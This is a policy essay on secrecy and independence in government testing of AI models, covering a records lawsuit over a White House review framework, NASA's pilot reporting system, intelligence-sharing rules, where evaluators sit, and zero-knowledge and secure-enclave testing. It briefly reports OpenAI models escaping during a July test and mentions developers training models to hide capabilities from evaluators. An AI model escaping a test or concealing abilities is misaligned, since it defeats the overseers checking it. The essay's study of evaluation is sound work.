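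The cyber director's office replied that limited resources would keep it from answering within 20 days. No agency had produced a record when the group sued on September 1, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, and the group narrowed its request. On October 30 the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none.

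The government also supplied an index that describes each record without revealing its contents, as freedom-of-information lawsuits usually require. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog account of the letter and index.

| Record | Pages | Government's grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
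| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; the 2015 sharing law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 sharing law; confidential business information |

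The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong. Those organisations have access, before the public does, to a model that may be able to break into networks, and a published list would show thieves which organisations have it. The government also says the names come from confidential customer lists.

It is harder to see why the whole framework must stay secret, especially since the executive order left the framework to define "use". The government has already shared it with AI companies, according to Protect Democracy. In August, a White House official defended keeping it private by saying that officials need not broadcast unclassified material. The national-security exemption covers only classified information, but the framework could have been unclassified in August and still qualify, because a special procedure lets an agency classify a document after someone requests it.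 Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's grounds for secrecy.

The government identified only one record on the programmes' legal authority, the draft order, and withheld it. The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle. A company deciding whether to report a flaw there still cannot check how the government may use the information.

The secrecy causes problems beyond this lawsuit. On June 12 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government at first let only trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, without publishing their names or the selection criteria, and lifted the controls on June 30. Without the criteria, companies left off such a list and other outsiders cannot tell whether officials had a security reason or favoured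 a competitor. Protect Democracy has not shown that any favouritism took place, and as the plaintiff it has an interest in presenting the secrecy as harmful.

Secrecy also makes the tests harder to improve. After OpenAI's models escaped during a test in July, OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Other evaluators could study what went wrong, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tests for the same failure. A court ruling would not fully solve this, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and the rules could apply to several before a judge decided.

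Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order behind the framework requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives the public no way to obtain the benchmark or its results through freedom-of-information requests. The order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. She accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. That is a reason to hide the test questions, but an auditor with security clearance could still check whether the agencies followed the rules.

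### How one clause protects both sides

Suppose a testing agreement requires the agency to keep "all information connected with the evaluation" confidential. The developer wants the clause because it keeps the system prompt, the scores and the attack records from competitors. But the clause also covers an email in which an official asks to keep the test account open for a spying operation. If a journalist requested the email, the agency could cite the clause to refuse, and the developer might never learn that the email existed.

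If the same agreement restricted use, the spying operation would breach it. But the secrecy clause would hide the evidence from the people who could complain, including the owners of the hacked network, who never signed the agreement. Title 13, the law in the table that restricts use most tightly, has survived partly because outsiders can read its rules and courts have interpreted them in public, even though census answers are secret.

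Congress exempted information shared under the 2015 sharing law from disclosure so that companies would report threats without exposing their weaknesses. The government now relies on that exemption to withhold a framework that officials helped to write. The exemption might cover passages describing a flaw or defence that a company had reported, but it is poorly suited to rules about who gets access and when. If the government is right that the law covers these records, the law's limits on use should apply to them too. An agency that claimed the exemption would then have trouble arguing that it could use the information however it liked.

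A better-drafted agreement could keep what the developer supplied confidential unless the developer waives that protection. It could also require the agency to publish the rules it wrote, the names of agencies that received access, and the number of times each asked for a new use. Inspectors general could see everything else. Some details would still have to stay secret, such as which agency has a particular unreleased model.

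Under freedom-of-information law, an agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and a judge can read withheld documents in private to check the agency's claims. The government says that nothing in the 60 pages can be separated. A judge could test that claim by reading the seven-page framework.

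## Separating evaluators from enforcement and intelligence

An agency can more easily obey legal limits on using information when it has no reason to break them. Under such limits, an agency that tests models' hacking skills and also conducts hacking operations must ignore useful material every time it opens a test file, and a regulator that receives a confession must refrain from acting on it. Some governments avoid this problem by sending candid information to a body that does neither enforcement nor hacking. People are also likely to tell such a body more.

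### How pilots came to report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

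The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of private pilots. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of the distrust of the FAA to an earlier study of near-collisions. Pilots and others who gave information for that study came to believe that the FAA had manipulated or left out what they supplied. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports.

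The FAA turned to NASA, which already studied human error in flying and had no power over licences. NASA agreed to act as an "honest broker". After the FAA accepted that the database would not name airlines or aircraft models, organisations of pilots and air traffic controllers agreed to recommend the system to their members. NASA began taking reports on April 15, 1976.

The FAA is not completely separate from the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It funds the system, while NASA pays the director to protect the system's independence, according to a NASA presentation (2017). The FAA did give up control of the raw reports.

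### What NASA does with a report

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for crimes and accidents because NASA passes those reports on with the names still attached. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, and informs the FAA of both. Eisenbraun notes that NASA did not screen reports for ordinary breaches of the flying rules.

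If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA warns the FAA or another responsible body without identifying the reporter. An analyst may call the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, as a receipt, and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details, so an airport may appear in the database as "ZZZ", and destroys the original. After that, the FAA cannot get the name from NASA's files, even if it demands it.

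Reporters get two protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The first is a use restriction. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. The second is a limited immunity for violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, such as from a controller. The agency can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

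- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

The immunity was once much broader and covered everyone involved in an incident if any one of them had reported it. In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

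Bond meant to keep the people who reported incidents anonymous, so the FAA would still have needed evidence from elsewhere. Many pilots did not understand or believe this. The head of the pilots' union said nobody would describe an incident in detail "and then have the FAA build a case against him".

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined Bond's complaint. In about 28% of the lost cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days allowed whether a report existed. In another 40%, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. By his figures, the immunity explained at most about a third of the lost cases. The FAA and the system's advisory committee agreed on a compromise that protected only the person who filed the report.

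Pilots kept reporting. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year, but by 1979 NASA was receiving more than 5,000. It received 106,087 in 2023, and the total had passed 2.3 million by April 2026. The FAA said in 2021 that NASA had never breached the system's confidentiality. This is the agencies' own account, and it could not cover leaks that nobody noticed. But pilots have strong reasons to complain if a report is used against them, and over 45 years such complaints would probably have surfaced.

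The evidence that the system prevents crashes is less direct. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts and credits the reports with helping shape the rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments, but it admits that nobody can count the accidents avoided. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common a hazard is.

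### Why aviation is easier than AI

NASA can publish most of what it learns because a report of a confusing instruction or a slippery runway mainly helps people avoid the danger. But a record of how to get past a model's safeguards is still dangerous after an evaluator removes every name. The evaluator also has reason to keep the record, to test the next model and to let an auditor check the score, whereas NASA can destroy its originals.

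A pilot is also easier to keep anonymous than an AI company, because thousands of pilots use the same airports. If an evaluator announced that an unnamed, unreleased model had broken into 26 of 40 practice networks, readers would suspect one of a handful of companies, and any further detail would narrow the list.

The immunity also helps a pilot more than it would help an AI developer. A pilot who reports may keep a licence that the FAA could have suspended. American developers need no federal licence to build a model, and a promise not to fine them would not address their greater worries, which are that rivals will learn their secrets or officials will delay a release.

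NASA had the expertise and had no interest in punishing pilots. Few organizations in AI have that combination. Many of the people who best understand how a model could break into a network are employed by AI developers or by agencies that conduct hacking operations.

AI evaluators could still copy how NASA handles exceptions to confidentiality. Pilots know in advance which reports NASA will pass on with a name, and NASA can warn others about a hazard without revealing who reported it. An AI testing centre could likewise promise to warn a software maker about a flaw without naming the model that found it.

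### The wall before September 11

Separation can also keep warnings from reaching the people who need them. The best-known American example is the "wall" between intelligence officers and criminal investigators.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court that could approve wiretaps on suspected foreign agents without requiring the government to show that the target had committed an ordinary crime. Prosecutors might have used these wiretaps to avoid the stricter rules for criminal ones, so courts and officials limited contact between prosecutors and intelligence investigators to prevent this. A 9/11 Commission staff statement, excerpted in National Review, gives the same reason for the limits.

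In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for sharing information across the wall. They were supposed to increase sharing (Los Angeles Times, *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*), but agents shared less than the rules allowed. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the Commission's staff, found in *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004) that officials had "widely misunderstood and misapplied" the procedures, which did not even cover information from the CIA or the NSA.

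In August 2001, the confusion kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, whom the CIA had linked to al-Qaeda. The FBI had learned that Mihdhar was in the United States, and the investigator, who was working on the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, wanted to join the search. FBI headquarters refused, citing the wall, and he replied in an angry email that someday someone would die because of it. Two weeks later, Mihdhar was one of the hijackers who crashed a plane into the Pentagon. The Commission concluded that the investigator could lawfully have searched for him, because the NSA had cleared its information for his use.

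Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, blames the wall itself. In a book extract on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he calls it one of the two civil-liberties measures that did most to cripple the search for the hijackers. The Commission's finding suggests that he is only partly right, since a clearer rule would have let the investigator take part. Still, any barrier must be clear to busy officials who fear breaking it, because many will share nothing if they cannot tell what it permits.

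Congress removed most of the wall within weeks of the attacks. The Patriot Act let the government use FISA surveillance when gathering intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance rather than "the purpose", and let intelligence officers consult criminal investigators. In November 2002 a special appeals court upheld the change and added that FISA, passed in 1978, had never required the wall.

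An AI testing centre forbidden to speak to intelligence agencies could repeat the mistake. If its staff found that a model had helped an anonymous user plan an attack on a water system, the rules would need to be clear enough for them to pass on the warning without asking a lawyer. The same rules could still bar the agency that received the warning from requesting the model for its own hacking.

### Searches of data already collected

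Since the wall came down, the dispute has moved from who may receive intelligence to who may search it. Section 702 of FISA, enacted in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year, and their conversations with Americans end up in the same databases, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The FBI can search those databases for an American's name.

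Critics want the FBI to get a court's approval before reviewing the results. Baker told Congress in January 2026 that requiring a new warrant for information the government had already collected would be a mistake when terrorism or espionage was at stake. His argument would also justify most repurposing, because the government usually holds the records already and the new purpose often sounds urgent.

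The FBI's record supports the critics. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during protests in 2020 and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, partly because it changed how it counts them. The drop suggests that internal rules can reduce misuse, but the public learned of the abuses only because judges reviewed the searches and officials declassified the opinion. In Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), critics argue that outsiders cannot verify the programme's compliance and that the government has disabled its oversight bodies.

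In April 2026 the House voted to renew Section 702. Its bill provided for approval by FBI lawyers, written reasons for each search and criminal penalties for misuse, but no warrant. The Senate refused to take up the bill, and the law lapsed on June 12. Collection has continued under court certifications that last until March 17, 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, though he wanted Congress to act before companies began refusing to comply. As of late November, Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which would avoid a separate vote on a warrant.

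A search rule of this kind could protect AI test files that have already reached an intelligence agency. The agency could keep a model's evaluation for defensive work, but an operations officer would need approval from a court or another outside body to open it. The rule would do less to encourage developers to be candid, because they would still know that the agency had the file.

### Where AI evaluators sit

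Different evaluators depend on different people, and none has quite the position that NASA has in aviation.

| Evaluator | Legal home | Answers to | Money | Power to punish developers | Ties to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system, for comparison | NASA | NASA | Mostly the aviation regulator | None | None in its role |
| CAISSI | US Commerce Department | The department and, reportedly, the White House | About $15 million in 2026 | None | Visiting NSA staff; classified testing |
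| UK AI Security Institute | British science and technology ministry | Ministers | About $80–90 million a year | None | Works with part of GCHQ |
| Private evaluators | Companies and non-profits | Their own managers or boards | Grants, contracts or fees | None | Depends on their contracts |
| Evaluators embedded in a developer | As above | As above, on terms the developer accepts | Depends on the arrangement | None | Depends on their other work |
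| Auditors in a draft US federal bill | Private, licensed by CAISSI | Their own managers; CAISSI could oversee them | Not yet settled | None; developers could ignore their advice | Through CAISSI, if at all |

None of these evaluators can fine a developer, so they already meet half of the aviation standard. The government bodies' closeness to intelligence agencies is harder to judge.

Separation matters most when an evaluator needs developers to be candid. Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and also sets the safety standards. The agency can combine these roles because it can test a car without knowing its maker's secrets. An evaluator that needs an unreleased model and the developer's own account of its weaknesses depends much more on what the developer chooses to reveal.

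### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes standards and has no regulatory power over AI. No statute defines the centre's job. The Trump administration renamed the centre in June 2025, assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations, and expected it to work closely with the Pentagon and the intelligence community, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The agreements of May 2026 added testing in classified settings.

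The White House has since taken more control. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as the centre's director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises an October report in The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The report also described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

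In November, the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The two reports may describe the same arrangement.

An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one. If Congress had put the centre under the White House, the law would set out who could give it orders. When staff answer informally to someone in another part of government, outsiders may not know who asked them to change a conclusion or pass on a file. The reports do not show that this has happened.

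The reporting line may also bring the centre closer to intelligence agencies. Clayton leads President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force while remaining Director of National Intelligence. Kratsios and Cairncross do not work for an intelligence agency, but Clayton oversees them and coordinates the government's AI work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights.

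### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and cannot order a developer to do anything, but it has closer links to intelligence and policing than its place in a science department suggests. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Earlier that year, the government announced a team at the institute that would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

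These ties mean that the protection depends on internal government rules that outsiders cannot easily check, though none of the ties proves that test data reaches GCHQ's hackers. The difficulty of checking those rules makes the unconfirmed report that British intelligence services had access to Mythos through the institute more troubling.

The institute has also done well by most measures. According to Transformer, it had more than three times CAISI's staff in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers have evidently been willing to let the institute test their models despite its ties to GCHQ, perhaps because a good finding before release helps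 them.

### Private evaluators and auditors

Private evaluators can more easily avoid ties to intelligence agencies, but they need the developer's permission to see anything important. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit an evaluator's access or skip its evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff can see problems that a week of remote testing would miss. They would also learn more information that a rival, or an agency that later hired them, would want.

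Bank supervision illustrates another risk, that evaluators working inside a company may become too deferential to it. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues she considered too deferential to the bank. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Her recordings do not prove that embedded examiners generally become too deferential. But evaluators at an AI developer may be more vulnerable to this pressure, because they would be there by invitation, without the examiners' legal powers or public employer.

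A law could strengthen auditors' position by requiring developers to hire them. California's legislature tried this in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required the largest developers to commission a yearly outside audit, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full report on request. Because the attorney general would also have enforced the law, developers would have had a reason to hide weaknesses from their auditors, as pilots did from the FAA. But the arrangement would have made it easier to punish a developer that ignored a serious warning.

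2026 laws in Illinois and California also envisage outside auditors. How they affect candour will depend on who can demand the full audit report and whether that official may use it as evidence. A legislature could send the auditor's working papers to a body without enforcement powers and give the attorney general only the conclusion. If the conclusion were unfavourable, the attorney general could investigate separately, much as the FAA can still act on a violation that a controller has seen.

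The federal draft known as the Great American AI Act would make CAISSI the body that licenses auditors. Developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. CAISSI could withdraw a licence, so auditors would have a reason to please it. If the White House or an intelligence agency could influence CAISSI, it could also influence the auditors.

### Who decides how much danger is acceptable

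Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to elected governments and regulators. Separating evaluators from enforcement and intelligence would not by itself fix this. They point to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the atomic bomb and later pioneered the study of risk in nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist should measure a danger and society should then decide whether to accept it.

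In their account, AI evaluators measure models without an agreed limit for the results. Developers use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case", which have strict meanings in engineering, for much looser checks. A military that relied on those checks could adopt a system that would fail the tests it applies to aircraft or nuclear equipment, and civilians could die as a result. Even an evaluator with no link to any intelligence agency could contribute to this by giving the system a reassuring score.

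Part of the April 2025 paper is out of date. It doubts that AI has had any definable success in military use, but intelligence agencies now compete for access to models because the models hack so well. The objection about limits has become stronger, however, because the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models cross it, the two jobs that Starr wanted to keep apart.

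### The case for closeness to power

People who want CAISSI closer to the White House also have evidence that officials can overlook an evaluator that is too independent. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The centre's head reportedly received a briefing on the technology's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days earlier, but Transformer found that their evaluations had little influence on the outcome. The decision came from a struggle between officials and business leaders who had the president's attention. According to Hindustan Times, a national security memorandum issued that month named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out the centre.

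Some people therefore hope that a closer link will bring CAISSI prominence and more money, Associated Press reports. The British institute's example appears to support this hope, since it has influence and ties to the centre of government. But it also has much more money and staff than CAISSI, so its influence may come from the quality of its work. CAISSI's experience so far is discouraging. Cairncross and other officials ended its public assessments, and its basic budget had not grown by November.

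Congress could strengthen the centre without tying it to the White House. In the summer of 2026 a House committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million for it. If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre by reorganising the Commerce Department. The bill would also order a study of moving the centre out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers and experience with nuclear secrets, or to the Department of State or War. The Department of War would offer the most money and military expertise, but the evaluators and the NSA would then answer to the same secretary.

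## Technical barriers that reveal a verdict but not the data

Moving an evaluator to a different department changes who can open its files, but the files still exist. Engineers have tried to design tests that never create sensitive files, so the tester learns very little beyond whether something passed. Much of the early work concerned nuclear warheads, because an inspector who measures a warhead closely enough to know it is real also learns something about how to build one.

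### Information barriers

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed warheads, and inspectors can check those limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty covering stored warheads would need another method, because the host (the country that owns the warheads) could put a dummy in a sealed container. Radiation measurements can expose a dummy, but they would also show an inspector what a real warhead is made of and how its parts fit together.

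An information barrier is a combination of hardware and software that sits between the measurement and the inspector. According to *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)*, a 2024 study that tested one, the barrier must let only non-sensitive information through, and that information must match what the detector measured.

British and Norwegian engineers built two prototypes to a joint design. Each had a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that showed a green light if the detector found the material that fuels a nuclear explosion and a red light if it did not. The engineers used radioactive cobalt in its place so that both teams could discuss every part of the design. The UK government concluded that such a system works only if both sides have "full trust and confidence" in how it operates.

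That trust is hard to earn, because each side has a reason to rig the device. An inspector could hide a memory chip in it and take the measurements home. The host could add a switch that turns the light green for any object. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe two separate checks. Before agreeing to use the device, the host makes sure it leaks nothing. At the start of every inspection, the inspector makes sure it still works as designed, because the host will probably have kept it since the last visit.

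Neither side in a warhead inspection can examine every circuit in a modern processor. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, report that almost thirty years of research had produced no widely accepted system for taking these measurements. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they are unlikely to have hidden anything in it for that purpose.

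### The zero-knowledge warhead check

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that doesn't need the sealed computer. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Their check shows whether two objects are the same without recording what either looks like.

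The inspector needs one warhead she already believes is real, such as one she picked at random from a deployed missile. She compares other objects with this reference, using tubes of gel that contain tiny droplets of liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

1. The two sides agree on a total, which is the number of bubbles a tube would collect if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
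2. The inspector announces the angles and positions she wants to measure.
3. The host knows the design, so he can work out how many bubbles a real warhead would allow at each position. In private, he exposes each tube to enough neutrons to make up the difference. He prepares one set of tubes for the reference and one for the object under inspection, and covers them.
4. The inspector chooses which set goes behind which object.
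5. The host fires neutrons through both objects.
6. The two sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every tube holds the agreed total, give or take random variation.

In an invented example, the agreed total is 5,000 bubbles and a true warhead adds 1,200 at one position, so the host preloads that tube with 3,800. A fake that blocks more neutrons adds only 900, for a total of 4,700. Neutron counts vary at random by roughly the square root of the total, here about 71, so the fake falls about four standard deviations short. A true warhead would fall that far short by chance less than once in 10,000 counts.

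A dishonest host could preload the fake's tube with 4,100 instead, so that it also ends at 5,000. The inspector's choice in step 4 defeats this.

| Object | Bubbles it adds | Final count in the 3,800 tube | Final count in the 4,100 tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warhead | 1,200 | 5,000 | 5,300 |
| Fake | 900 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The host escapes detection only if the inspector happens to put the 3,800 tube behind the true warhead and the 4,100 tube behind the fake. Half the time she will do the opposite, and both counts will be wrong. If they repeat the test with fresh tubes, his chance of escaping every round falls to one in four after two rounds and one in 32 after five. Two tubes with the same preload would not help him, because the counts for the true warhead and the fake would still differ by 300 bubbles.

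A true warhead reveals nothing because the inspector already knew the count would be about 5,000, and she never sees the 3,800 preloaded bubbles and the 1,200 from the test separately. The random variation in the count must not reveal anything either. If the host could preload exactly 3,800 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from the 1,200 neutrons that passed through the warhead, and the counts would vary by about 35 instead of 71. An inspector who measured that variation over many tests could square it and recover the secret 1,200. The host avoids this by preloading with real neutrons, whose own randomness makes the total vary exactly as a plain count of 5,000 would.

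The protection covers only an honest host. If the host presents a fake, the inspector learns something about his preloads from the pattern of wrong counts, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

### A trial with metal cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on an arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes under a black cover. The test used seven tubes and an agreed total of about 1,200. An identical arrangement passed. They also tested four fakes: a mirror image, one with an extra steel cube, one missing a steel cube and one with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. The first three failed by margins that chance would produce less than once in a trillion tests. The last was harder to detect, since chance would produce a similar result about once in 77 tests. For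 differences that small, they suggested a stricter threshold or repeated measurements. The trial used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how well the method would work on a warhead.

In a larger inspection, if a host presents ten objects, nine of them fake, and the measurement misses a mismatch one time in ten, the host escapes detection in a single round 19% of the time.

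A panel from the US weapons laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015). The panel liked the inspector's late choice, which would work with any kind of detector. Its main objection was that the test proves only that objects match. Ten identical empty containers would pass, so the test depends on having a genuine reference warhead and guarding it for years.

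The panel also pointed out that an honest host can reveal secrets by accident. If an object sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the counts. If the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the untouched preloads, which are the warhead's image in negative. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) suggested that the inspector photograph the tubes but leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the tubes alone and releases them if they contain nothing unexpected. The inspector compares the released tubes with her photographs to check that he has not altered them. But a host who can withhold results could also hide a failed test, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many he may withhold.

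### A private test inside a sealed chip

In the warhead check, only the host has a secret to protect, but in an AI test both sides do. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The evaluator wants to protect the test questions, because a developer that sees them could train the model to score higher or hide what it can do.

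A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two parties can use one.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature.
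2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of all the software it has loaded and signs it.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expected.
4. They submit their code, and nothing runs until both have approved it. If one side wants to hide part of its code, the software confirms that the hidden part uses only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
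5. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to whoever is supposed to have it, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, first tried this with the British institute and Anthropic in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on the code. The researcher could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft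 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot protected no confidential material.

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. One tester, AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had ever processed. The other, Singapore's AI safety institute, used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

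Isaac and colleagues say that cryptography can verify the privacy of both sides. The technical report is more cautious. In theory, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave. But in this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and checked the fingerprint. Some of its code also stayed closed to inspection, because rewriting the model with open components would have taken too much engineering. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew about the closed code and accepted it. There is no evidence that Google looked at the questions, and it had little to gain from doing so in a demonstration. But AVERI, like a warhead inspector, had to trust a device built and kept by the other side.

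Enclaves have also proved easier to break into than their makers hoped. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. But in October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000 and a direct connection to a server's memory, they extracted the keys that Intel's chips use to prove an enclave is genuine, which would let an attacker forge the signed fingerprint. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop attacks by someone with physical access. This matters when a government evaluator tests a developer's model on the developer's own machines, because the developer has that access.

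*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes purpose-built hardware that would guarantee that each side learns only the final result. The devices could also show that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, so an outsider could check a model's growing abilities without having access to it. Before testers could use the devices, though, somebody would have to build them and persuade both sides that nobody had rigged them.

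### Mathematical proofs of a score

A developer can also prove a test score mathematically, without trusted hardware. It publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits it to one model without revealing the weights. It then runs that model on the test and produces a short proof that a model with this fingerprint gave these answers. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. In 2024 Tobin South and colleagues showed how to package such proofs as certificates that a private model had reached a stated score on a public test.

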